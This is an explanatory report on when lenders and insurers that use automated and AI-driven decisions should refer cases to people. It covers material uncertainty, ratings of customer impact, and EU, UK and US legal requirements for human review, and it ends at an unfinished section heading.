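# Keeping human judgement in automated lending and insurance decisions

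## How automated lending and insurance decisions work, and where people come in

In automated lending and insurance, software approves or refuses loans, prices policies, blocks payments, freezes accounts and settles or rejects claims. Lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades, and insurers have long relied on fixed rules. Both now also use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases, and generative AI, which reads documents and drafts text. Many decisions take effect before anyone at the firm reviews them. The rest go to an underwriter (the employee who decides whether to lend or insure, and on what terms) or a claims handler, who can accept or overrule the software's proposal.

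A firm that builds such a system has to choose which cases go to a person and make sure that person's review is useful. Both are hard because people are slow and expensive, disagree with each other, and may start clicking "approve" without reading after a few hundred routine files.

In this report, the decision pipeline is the sequence of data, models, rules and people that turns an application, transaction or claim into an outcome. A referral passes a case from the automated system to a person before the outcome takes effect.

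### A loan application

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies online for a £12,000 loan over four years. The figures are illustrative, but the steps follow the usual order in consumer lending.

1. Software checks the data. It matches the applicant to a credit file, verifies his identity and compares the income he declared with the payments into his bank account. If something fails to match, a member of staff repairs the record, for instance by finding out whether two files under slightly different addresses belong to the same man. Nobody is judging his creditworthiness yet.
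2. A model turns the data into a score, here a probability of default: the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay. His comes out at 6%. People shape this step beforehand, when they build and test the model, and leave it alone in the individual case.
3. Policy rules apply whatever the score. The bank may refuse anyone who is currently bankrupt, or whose repayments would exceed a set share of income. Credit managers write these rules, and a senior underwriter may have authority to waive some of them.
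4. The case gets an automatic outcome or a referral. This bank approves automatically below 4% and refuses automatically above 9%. Those are its referral thresholds (a threshold can also be an amount of money or a measure of uncertainty), and the range between them is the referral band. At 6% the electrician goes to an underwriter. She asks for two years of tax returns, learns that his income dipped last spring because he had broken a wrist, and approves the loan. If the system had recommended refusal, her approval would be an override, meaning a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's recommendation.
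5. The bank notifies the customer. After a refusal the notice usually gives reasons and a way to challenge them, partly because the law in many places requires it. A complaint brings in another person, but by then the outcome has taken effect, so an appeal does not count as a referral.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft reports that several banks use models to approve or decline requests for new credit and higher credit limits, mainly in credit cards and car finance.

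Generative AI is changing the underwriter's own work. A medium-sized regional bank described in the FSB's draft built an assistant for small-business lending that extracts figures from financial documents and writes a preliminary credit proposal. This cut the time needed to prepare a proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with "over 80%" accuracy, so nearly one figure in five could be wrong, and an approver working from the draft still has to check it against the accounts. The tool also matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and signs of fraud in every test case, though the FSB does not give the number of cases.

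### A motor claim

Most of the work in handling an insurance claim is establishing what happened. Say a driver reports through an app that a van has hit her parked car, and uploads photographs. Software confirms that the policy was in force that day and that nobody has claimed for the same damage before. One model produces a fraud score and another estimates the repair at £1,400. Under the insurer's rules, a claim goes to a handler if anyone was injured, the drivers dispute who was at fault, or the cost exceeds £3,000. None of these applies, so the software authorises the repair and messages the customer within minutes. The only people involved are those who wrote the rules and, perhaps, a colleague who later checks a sample of settled claims.

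If the van driver instead insists that she was reversing, the repair estimate is just as good, but the photographs cannot show who was moving. A handler has to take both accounts, look for a witness or a dashcam recording, compare the damage with each story and decide who was at fault.

Rew and Shorkend, lawyers at the South African firm Webber Wentzel, imagine a similar division of labour after a collision with a driverless taxi. A chatbot has collected the details, a screening model has cleared the claim of fraud, and the handler is waiting for the vehicle's computer logs. They set the scene in the near future but say such processes are already in use and becoming common in South Africa.

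Insurers use the same arrangement before they sell a policy. A large international insurer described in the FSB's draft receives about 4,000 emailed requests a month for a preliminary view of a client. Software now writes a first version of each assessment in roughly 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews it. Staff used to need a day for simple cases and two or three days for complex ones. The formal application comes later, which leaves time to correct mistakes.

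People can also review the rules and leave the individual cases to the software. A bank in the same draft uses an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little human direction) to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it goes live, and the agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the rules for card fraud. This concentrates human judgement in the approval of rules, so one careless approval could affect every customer whose payments fit the pattern.

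### How much firms automate

The most recent large survey from a regulator is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, which may explain part of the rise.

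Of the 105 firms that gave more detailed answers, 80% have deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% have agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% have deployed or plan to deploy agents that approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

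Those numbers can suggest more human control than there is. A scorecard that refuses a credit-card application in two seconds is not an agent, so a bank could decide most of its card applications without a person and still report no autonomous agents. The 2024 survey measured automated decision-making more directly. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of AI use cases that year involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system decides a range of cases alone and leaves others to people.

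The headline percentages are also shares of firms, with large and small firms counted equally. In 2026, the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those with high materiality, a firm's rating of how much depends on a system.

Insurers seem to be behind banks in adopting AI in some countries. Rew and Shorkend cite a November 2025 joint report by South Africa's two financial regulators that put AI adoption at 52% among banks and 8% among insurers, with insurers planning to expand into underwriting and claims. The FSB gives no percentages by sector, but it describes banks as more cautious about using AI in core customer-facing decisions than in back-office work, and insurers as gradually replacing or supplementing their older rule-based systems. None of these figures measures the share of loans or claims decided without a person, which would be the most useful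 number for a designer.

### Why firms keep a person, and what it costs

One argument for keeping a person involved is that they can be more accurate on unusual cases. A model learns from past cases, and few of those involve an electrician with a broken wrist. The underwriter did better because she could ask for a document and understand what it meant. Without such an advantage, a reviewer who looks at the same data as the model has no obvious reason to be more accurate.

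Accountability is another reason to involve people, because someone has to be able to explain a decision and answer for it. The FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), which reports on examples the regulator published in October 2026. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). This is a good reason to put a named person in charge of the pipeline, but a weaker reason to refer any particular loan, since a manager can answer for a system without reading each file.

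Human involvement can also help firms treat customers fairly. People in difficulty may need to explain themselves to someone who can respond. One firm that the FCA praised keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser. Human review may also catch bias in the data. The FSB warns that biased outcomes generate new data that then influence later decisions. In lending, a bank that wrongly refuses a group of applicants never sees them repay, so its records never show the mistake.

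But human review also adds delay and expense. For the insurer handling 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments, a day's wait on each adds up, and so do the salaries. Human decisions can also be inconsistent, which is harder to see. Two underwriters can reach different answers on the same file, as can one underwriter on different days, and the FSB lists more consistent credit assessments among the gains from AI tools. Reviewers can also bring in their own prejudices or simply follow the system's output (automation bias).

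So the presence of a reviewer proves little. In *It's still not magic*, a study of AI risks for the London Foundation for Banking & Finance, Patel argues that human intervention works only if people have the time, expertise, authority and confidence to challenge the system. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, quotes a global survey concluding that "traditional manual oversight" suits this technology poorly and that errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions. If so, firms need to look for errors more actively, but reading more files one at a time may be a bad way to do it.

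### Material uncertainty

A referral takes time and money, so it should have some chance of improving the decision. That chance depends on which of three kinds of doubt the case raises.

The first is chance. Among a hundred borrowers who match the electrician in everything anyone could check today, about six will default if the 6% figure is right. The cause might be an illness next year or a client's bankruptcy, and nobody can find out now which six it will be. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A bank covers the losses through its interest rate and reserves, but an underwriter can't reduce the uncertainty.

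Ignorance about this particular case, usually called epistemic uncertainty, is different because more information would remove it. The electrician's tax returns and the taxi's computer logs both exist, for example. A referral helps most with this kind of uncertainty.

The remaining kind is doubt about whether the model still fits current conditions. The 6% comes from people who borrowed in earlier years. If interest rates have since doubled, or the bank has started taking applications through a new broker, borrowers with the same data might default at a rate of 10%. The FSB notes that models trained on historical data may underperform in new market conditions. This is also ignorance, and many textbooks class it as epistemic uncertainty. It deserves separate treatment because no document from the electrician could settle it. The bank has to compare predictions with results across many borrowers,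 and defaults take months to appear.

Firms may pay least attention to this last doubt. Legal 500 reports that in the 2026 UK survey, controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms.

Material uncertainty is doubt about a case, or about the model itself, large enough that resolving it could change the decision. The doubt counts only if someone could obtain the information or analysis needed to resolve it before the outcome takes effect. Without this limit, pure chance would make every loan materially uncertain, since any lender would decide differently if it could see the future.

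Suppose the bank refuses a loan when the estimated probability of default is above *t*, and the obtainable evidence could move that estimate to any value between *l* and *u*. By this definition, the uncertainty is material if *t* lies between *l* and *u*.

Suppose *t* is 8%. The electrician's estimate is 6%, but his tax returns could move it to anywhere from 3% to 11%, so the uncertainty is material. A second applicant has almost no credit history and an estimate of 30%, which better information could move to anywhere from 18% to 45%. Her range is much wider, but the bank would refuse her at either end of it, so the uncertainty is not material. A wide margin of error is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether uncertainty is material. The same test applies to doubt about the model. If the true rate for borrowers like the electrician might be 10%, the decision could change for all of them.

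"Material uncertainty" already has fixed meanings in auditing and property valuation. In auditing, it means serious doubt about whether a company can continue in business, which the company must disclose in its accounts. In property valuation, a valuer declares it when market conditions or a lack of evidence make a valuation less reliable than usual, as many did when the pandemic halted sales in March 2020. A bank considering a commercial mortgage could find both kinds in the same file, along with an uncertain prediction about the borrower from its own model, so its procedures should specify which one triggers a referral.

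### Uncertainty and customer impact

The test for material uncertainty does not cover customer impact, which is how much a decision would harm the person it concerns if it were wrong, and how hard that harm would be to undo. Material uncertainty and customer impact vary independently.

Suppose a policyholder wants £15 back for breakdown cover that she says she cancelled before renewal. The insurer's records conflict, and the software estimates a 50% chance that she is right. A single email could settle the question, so the uncertainty is material. But a wrong answer would cost somebody only £15, and the insurer could correct it the following week, so it may be sensible to pay her without investigating further.

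Suppose a man with a history of heart disease applies for life cover. The model estimates a 98% chance that he falls outside the risks the insurer accepts, and easily obtained evidence seems unlikely to change this. If the insurer wrongly refuses him, perhaps because his record contains another patient's diagnosis, his family goes without protection. If he dies before anyone notices the mistake, an apology or refund would not put it right.

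A pipeline that referred cases on uncertainty alone would send the £15 case to a person and let the refusal of life cover go through without review. Patel says more generally that "mostly right" may be good enough for some tasks in finance and dangerous for others. The FSB's final guidance, which replaced the June draft on 15 October 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that it calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

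## When the law requires a person to decide or to review

Sometimes the law decides whether a person has to look at a case, whatever the firm thinks of its uncertainty or customer impact. It does so less often than many people assume. The rules that apply to lenders and insurers make four different demands:

- **A person before the decision.** Someone must assess the case before the outcome takes effect. EU data protection law requires this unless an exception applies, and some US states require a clinician to decide before a health insurer refuses treatment.
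- **A person on request.** Software may decide alone, but the customer can then ask someone at the firm to look again. The UK now takes this approach to most lending decisions.
- **A person overseeing the system.** Someone competent must monitor the system and be able to disregard its output or stop it. That person need not read every case. The EU's AI Act will require this from December 2027.
- **Reasons for the outcome.** The firm must explain a refusal, but no person has to have made it. This is the position in US federal credit law.

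Meeting one legal requirement does not satisfy the others. For example, a US bank whose underwriters read every application still breaks the law if its refusal letters do not give proper reasons.

### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A decision is solely automated if a firm makes it without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement means that a person who understands the case and has authority to change the outcome reviews the decision before it takes effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision.

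The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, and that a firm can break it even if no customer complains. The court rejected another possible reading of the article, that a "right not to be subject to" these decisions lets a firm automate until somebody objects.

A firm may still automate the decision under one of three exceptions:

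- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The customer has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on the contract or on consent to automate a decision must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automation must provide at least the same rights. Article 22 therefore requires a person to be involved before the decision is made or, under an exception, when the customer asks.

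The GDPR sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. A firm can base a solely automated decision on these data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest grounded in law. A life insurer that uses answers about heart disease in such a decision must meet this test as well as qualify for an exception to the general ban on solely automated decisions.

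For lenders, the word "necessary" is hard to interpret. On a strict reading, automation is not necessary if an underwriter could have made the same decision, but on a looser one, it is necessary if the firm could not otherwise offer instant credit at that price. Consent is an uncertain alternative, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and someone who needs a loan may feel unable to refuse.

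In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would settle this question in favour of firms. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. Governments also seem to have been unconvinced. The Council of the European Union revised the proposal in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped.

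A Council draft is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament must also agree before the GDPR changes. Until then, the existing Article 22 applies, including its unclear test of necessity. The AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 are a separate law and do not change Article 22.

### When a score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy scores from credit reference agencies. This can leave an applicant with nobody to ask about a refusal, as happened to the woman called OQ in the 2023 judgment. A lender had turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

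The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its calculation to her, and the lender could not have explained it because it had never seen the calculation.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating producing the score as itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the GDPR does not define "decision", and that the preamble suggests a broad meaning, which can include calculating a probability of repayment. SCHUFA made that calculation automatically. The score also significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court's findings, a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

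SCHUFA therefore needed an exception of its own. The German court identified only one possible basis for one, a national law on credit scoring, and seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

The ruling's reach is less clear. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, observed that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Another agency might fall outside the ruling if it could show that its clients regularly lend to people with poor scores. The reasoning may also apply beyond credit. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score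 or probability. A company that sells fraud scores could be in SCHUFA's position if insurers reject almost every claim it flags.

The main lesson for a designer is that putting an underwriter at the end of the pipeline may not be enough. If she refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, the score may still determine the outcome, even though she signs each refusal. The electrician's case in the previous section was different because the underwriter got his tax returns and based her decision on them. When a bank produces the score itself, there is no outside agency to consider, and the legal question is whether the underwriter's involvement is meaningful.

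### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles do not apply retroactively, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), so the old rule still governs a refusal made in January 2026. Article 22A defines the decisions covered, 22B restricts the use of special category data, 22C sets out safeguards, and 22D lets ministers add detail through regulations.

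Before the change, a UK lender needed one of the same three exceptions as a lender in the EU. Now it can make solely automated decisions on almost any lawful basis for using personal data. It can rely on its own legitimate interests after weighing them against the customer's, so it no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, a lender still cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of approved public-interest purposes that firms can use without this weighing.

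The old approach survives for special category data. A firm may base a significant decision on such data without meaningful human involvement only in these circumstances:

- The decision rests entirely on the customer's explicit consent.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, and a substantial public interest condition applies.
- The law requires or authorises the decision, and a substantial public interest condition applies.

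The restriction applies even if the decision rests only partly on special category data, so one health question on a form can trigger it. This affects life and health insurers most. They may still be able to automate under the substantial public interest condition for insurance in the Data Protection Act 2018, but they have to show that they meet it. Lenders can trigger the restriction by accident if their model uses bank transactions, which may include payments to a clinic or a trade union. The lender should know whether these payments affect the score.

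Whenever a firm makes a significant decision by solely automated means, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The firm must:

1. give the customer information about the decision;
2. enable the customer to make representations about it;
3. enable the customer to obtain human intervention;
4. enable the customer to contest it.

Making representations is different from contesting a decision. An applicant makes representations when she explains that she missed a payment while she was in hospital. She contests the refusal when she asks the bank to reverse it. A complaints form that collects explanations but never leads to a changed decision seems to allow only representations.

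The ICO's draft guidance also treats a system as making a decision when it evaluates personal information, but not when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example of such a rule is a shop's system rejecting types of payment card the business does not accept. A bank's rule against lending to anyone currently bankrupt may therefore fall outside Articles 22A to 22D. A rule that refuses everyone with a probability of default above 9% almost certainly falls within them, because a model has to evaluate each applicant before the rule can apply.

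Firms should be careful about relying on such details, because the guidance was still a draft in June 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March, and Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026) gave 29 May as the closing date for comments, with a final version to follow. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions later in the year. The final guidance or the code could change the line between a rule and a decision, although the articles themselves are already law.

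### Explaining a decision in the EU

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know what it was based on. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract established what that phrase means.

A mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the judgment, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had relied on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

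An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company should have to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. The company would also have to give CK a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation.

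In February 2025, the CJEU held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A firm cannot avoid explaining by saying that its model is too complicated.

The CJEU suggested that one way to explain a decision might be to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank might explain that it would have approved the loan if her monthly income had been £300 higher. She can then correct the figure if the bank recorded it wrongly, or, if it is right, see that arguing about her address history would be pointless.

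A firm can also no longer cite trade secrets to refuse all disclosure. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of the case, explains that a firm claiming secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The firm therefore needs a record of how it reached each decision, even if it doesn't want to show a customer all of it.

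### Reasons for refusal in the US

US federal law does not require a person to make, approve or reconsider an ordinary credit decision. It focuses on the notice a lender must give after refusing credit.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. When the lender has used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. The lender could cite "insufficient credit history" if the length of her history was among the main factors that lowered her score.

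When a refusal relies on a report from a credit reference agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The lender must disclose any credit score that contributed to the refusal. The Act also applies to insurers that refuse cover or charge more because of such a report.

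The same notice must tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. US law makes the lender explain the refusal and sends the applicant to the agency only to check the facts. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, EU law can treat both companies as having made a decision.

The US approach has advantages. Lenders must routinely give reasons, and a wrong reason can reveal a mistake in the file. A notice of those reasons does not account for circumstances such as a broken wrist, but Regulation B gives the applicant a limited chance to explain them. If a lender considers credit history, it must also consider, at her request, any information she presents suggesting that the history does not accurately reflect her creditworthiness. The regulation does not explicitly require a human to consider that information.

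### California and Colorado

Two states will go further from 1 January 2027. California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology, approved in September 2025, give businesses until then to comply. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial and lending services, but not decisions to refuse or price an insurance policy, because the state's privacy regulator removed insurance from the rules while drafting them.

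A business covered by the rules must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, give them access to information about its use, and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if customers can appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules may have a limited effect on banks, however, because the underlying statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That probably includes much of what people put in a loan application.

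Colorado's law does cover insurance. The legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to automated technology that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions. Data Privacy + Cybersecurity Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending and insurance among those decisions. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law no longer requires companies to assess the impact of their systems. It keeps requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it makes special accommodations for insurers and creditors, so they should check which general duties apply to them.

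Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law's start date. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) adds that a Trump administration executive order challenges state AI laws more generally.

### Overseeing the system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

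"Natural persons" in these entries means human beings, so a model that scores only companies is not covered, although one that scores a self-employed electrician probably is. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. Claims handling is also excluded, even in life insurance, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing.

The creditworthiness entry also exempts systems that detect financial fraud. In the Act's preamble, the European Union applies similar reasoning to fraud detection provided for by EU law and to models that calculate how much capital banks and insurers must hold. The exemption does not affect the GDPR, so Article 22 can still apply if a fraud model freezes someone's account before anyone reviews the case.

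For high-risk systems, the Act divides oversight duties between the developer and the firm that uses the system. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also monitor the system and tell customers when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

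Neither article requires a person to read every loan application. Article 14 does require two people to verify individual results from certain biometric identification systems, which suggests that the legislators required case-by-case review explicitly where they wanted it. A bank could probably meet the oversight duties with a trained team that monitors results, investigates anomalies and can suspend the model, but it would still have to deal with Article 22 separately.

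A bank's AI system can still be high-risk even if an underwriter makes the final decision. Freshfields reads the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, as meaning that human involvement does not exempt a system, and that it matters more whether the AI materially influences the decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The regulation's preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. Systems already in use by the new date come under the duties only after a significant change in design. A bank could therefore keep an old scorecard outside the oversight rules for some time, although that would be a poor reason to postpone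 replacing an inaccurate model.

Adding a reviewer thus has very different legal effects depending on the rule:

| Rule | Does a reviewer take the decision outside the rule? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful and comes before the outcome takes effect. A score supplier may still be covered. |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, on the same condition. |
| California's automated decision rules | Yes, if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. |
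| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Not if the system still materially influences the decision. |
| EU AI Act | No, according to the draft guidelines. |
| US federal credit notices | No. The lender owes reasons whoever made the decision. |

### One refused loan under three laws

The applicant from the previous section who has almost no credit history applies online. The bank's model puts her probability of default at 30%, and software refuses her within seconds. Nobody at the bank has seen the application, and the model used no special category data.

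In the EU, this is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, so the bank has broken the law unless an exception applies. It will probably argue that the decision was necessary for entering into the loan contract, or that she gave explicit consent by ticking a box. If either argument works, the refusal can stand for now. She can ask for an explanation, and the bank might tell her that two years of repayments on any form of credit would have brought her below the threshold. She can then ask for a person to review the refusal, and send evidence that she has paid her rent on time for eight years. If neither works, offering her a review afterwards does not make the original refusal lawful.

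A UK bank can presume the refusal is lawful as long as it has a lawful basis, such as legitimate interests, and provides the four safeguards. It must give her information about the decision, and she can send the same rent records and contest the refusal. If she does nothing, nobody at the bank has to look at her case.

A US bank that rejects a loan applicant must notify her within 30 days and give specific reasons or tell her how to get them. She might learn that her credit history is too short. If the bank used a credit agency's report, she can get a copy and may discover that the agency left out a loan she repaid. She can have the report corrected and apply again. She can also send her rent records with the new application and ask the bank to consider them. The bank must then consider whether they show that her credit history understates her creditworthiness, but federal law does not require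 a person to read the records.

The same bank could run one pipeline in all three places if it referred every proposed refusal to an underwriter for meaningful review. That would deal with Article 22 and its UK replacement, but it would be expensive. It might also achieve little for this applicant, because the previous section assumed that the obtainable evidence could lower her estimate only to 18%, well above the bank's refusal threshold. A cheaper design would automate clear refusals where the law allows it, send a useful explanation with each one, and reserve underwriters for uncertain applications and customers who challenge the result.

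### Whether a right to challenge is enough

The ICO describes the UK reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Digital rights groups opposed a similar move in the EU. According to EDRi (2026), they were concerned that under the Commission's proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

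The best argument for a prohibition is that it protects people who never complain. Many applicants do not know that software refused them, and others lack the time or confidence to object. A prohibition makes the firm justify automation before it starts, and a regulator can intervene without waiting for a complaint. A prohibition can also prevent harm that a later review cannot repair. If a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage and takes three weeks to reconsider, the seller may have found another buyer.

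Defenders of a right to challenge can reply that the prohibition often has the same result. Once a lender relies on the contract exception, its EU customer gets an automated refusal and a right to human review, much like a customer in the UK. A ban may also encourage firms to employ reviewers who confirm refusals with little scrutiny, so that the decisions no longer count as solely automated. A customer who challenges a decision often brings new information, which gives the reviewer a better chance of improving on the model's decision.

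Whether a right to challenge refusals helps more people than reviewing every refusal depends on how many people use that right and how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 5% of them challenge the decision. If reviewers correct 60% of the challenged cases, 30 people get their loans and 970 do not. If a person instead reviewed every refusal before it took effect, catching 20% of the errors would help 200 people, but catching only 2% would help 20, fewer than the right to challenge does.

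In general, reviewing every refusal corrects more errors than relying on customers to challenge them if reviewers catch a larger share of wrongful refusals than challenges correct. The share corrected by challenges is the share of wrongly refused customers who challenge, multiplied by the share of those challenges that succeed. In the example, this is 5% × 60%, or 3%. The comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing thousands of correct refusals, the good decisions that reviewers might overturn by mistake, and the harm done while a customer waits for an appeal.

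A prohibition on fully automated decisions seems better when few people would challenge a wrong decision or the harm is hard to undo, as long as the reviewers are good enough to notice mistakes. For small, reversible decisions with clear explanations and an easy appeal, a right to challenge may work as well and cost much less. The UK's new rules have applied only since February 2026, so it is too early to know how many customers will use them. Firms can record how many refusals their own customers challenge and how many of those challenges succeed. They should also have someone review a random sample of unchallenged refusals, since few challenges could mean either that the decisions are good or that customers have given up.

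## Rating how much a decision can harm the customer

Data protection law divides decisions into those that significantly affect someone and those that don't. That division is too coarse for allocating reviewers' time. A wrongly frozen bank account and a wrongly refused credit card can both be significant, but a bank with few reviewers available should probably send them to the frozen account first. The bank needs to rate customer impact on more than two levels, and regulators leave most of the work of building that rating to the firm.

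### A rating procedure

The firm should rate one outcome at a time. "Credit card applications" is too broad a category, because a wrong refusal leaves someone without a card, while a wrong approval can leave someone with debts she can't repay. The rater assumes that the decision is wrong and that nobody at the firm will look at it before it takes effect, and then answers five questions:

1. **What does the customer lose?** The loss is low if it is a nuisance or a sum she can absorb. It is medium if she has to change her plans or go without something useful. It is high if she may be unable to pay for food or rent, or may lose her home, her livelihood or the cover her family depends on.
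2. **Can the firm undo it?** A refund with interest undoes an overcharge. Unfreezing an account doesn't undo the rent payment that bounced in the meantime.
3. **How soon would the error surface?** A customer whose card stops working at a supermarket till finds out at once. One who pays £60 a year too much for home insurance may never know.
4. **How vulnerable is the customer?** The same loss does more harm to someone who is ill, recently bereaved or without savings. Some members of the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), which represents national actuarial bodies, wanted financial literacy to count here too.
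5. **How many people does the decision reach?** This includes everyone the same error would affect, whether or not they complain.

The rater sets a starting level based on the customer's loss. She raises it by one level if the harm would continue after the error is corrected, or if the error could go unnoticed long enough for the harm to build up. She bases the rating on the customers the decision would hurt most, unless the firm can reliably identify them and treat them separately.

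Averaging 1-to-3 scores across the questions can hide serious harm. Wrongly refusing life cover could leave a family with nothing. It might score 3 for loss, 3 for reversibility, 3 for late discovery, 2 for vulnerability and 1 for reach, but the average is 2.4, which rounds to only "medium".

Reach, the number of customers affected, also belongs in a separate column. Customer impact concerns one person, while reach helps to determine the materiality of the whole system. Suppose renewal software overcharges 200,000 customers by £15 each. Together they lose £3 million, but paying someone to read every renewal letter would be a poor way to prevent it. Testing the software before release and checking a sample of letters would probably work better. If an insurer refuses life cover to only 40 people a month, however, it could be worth having someone read each file.

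### When a firm cannot tell who will be badly hurt

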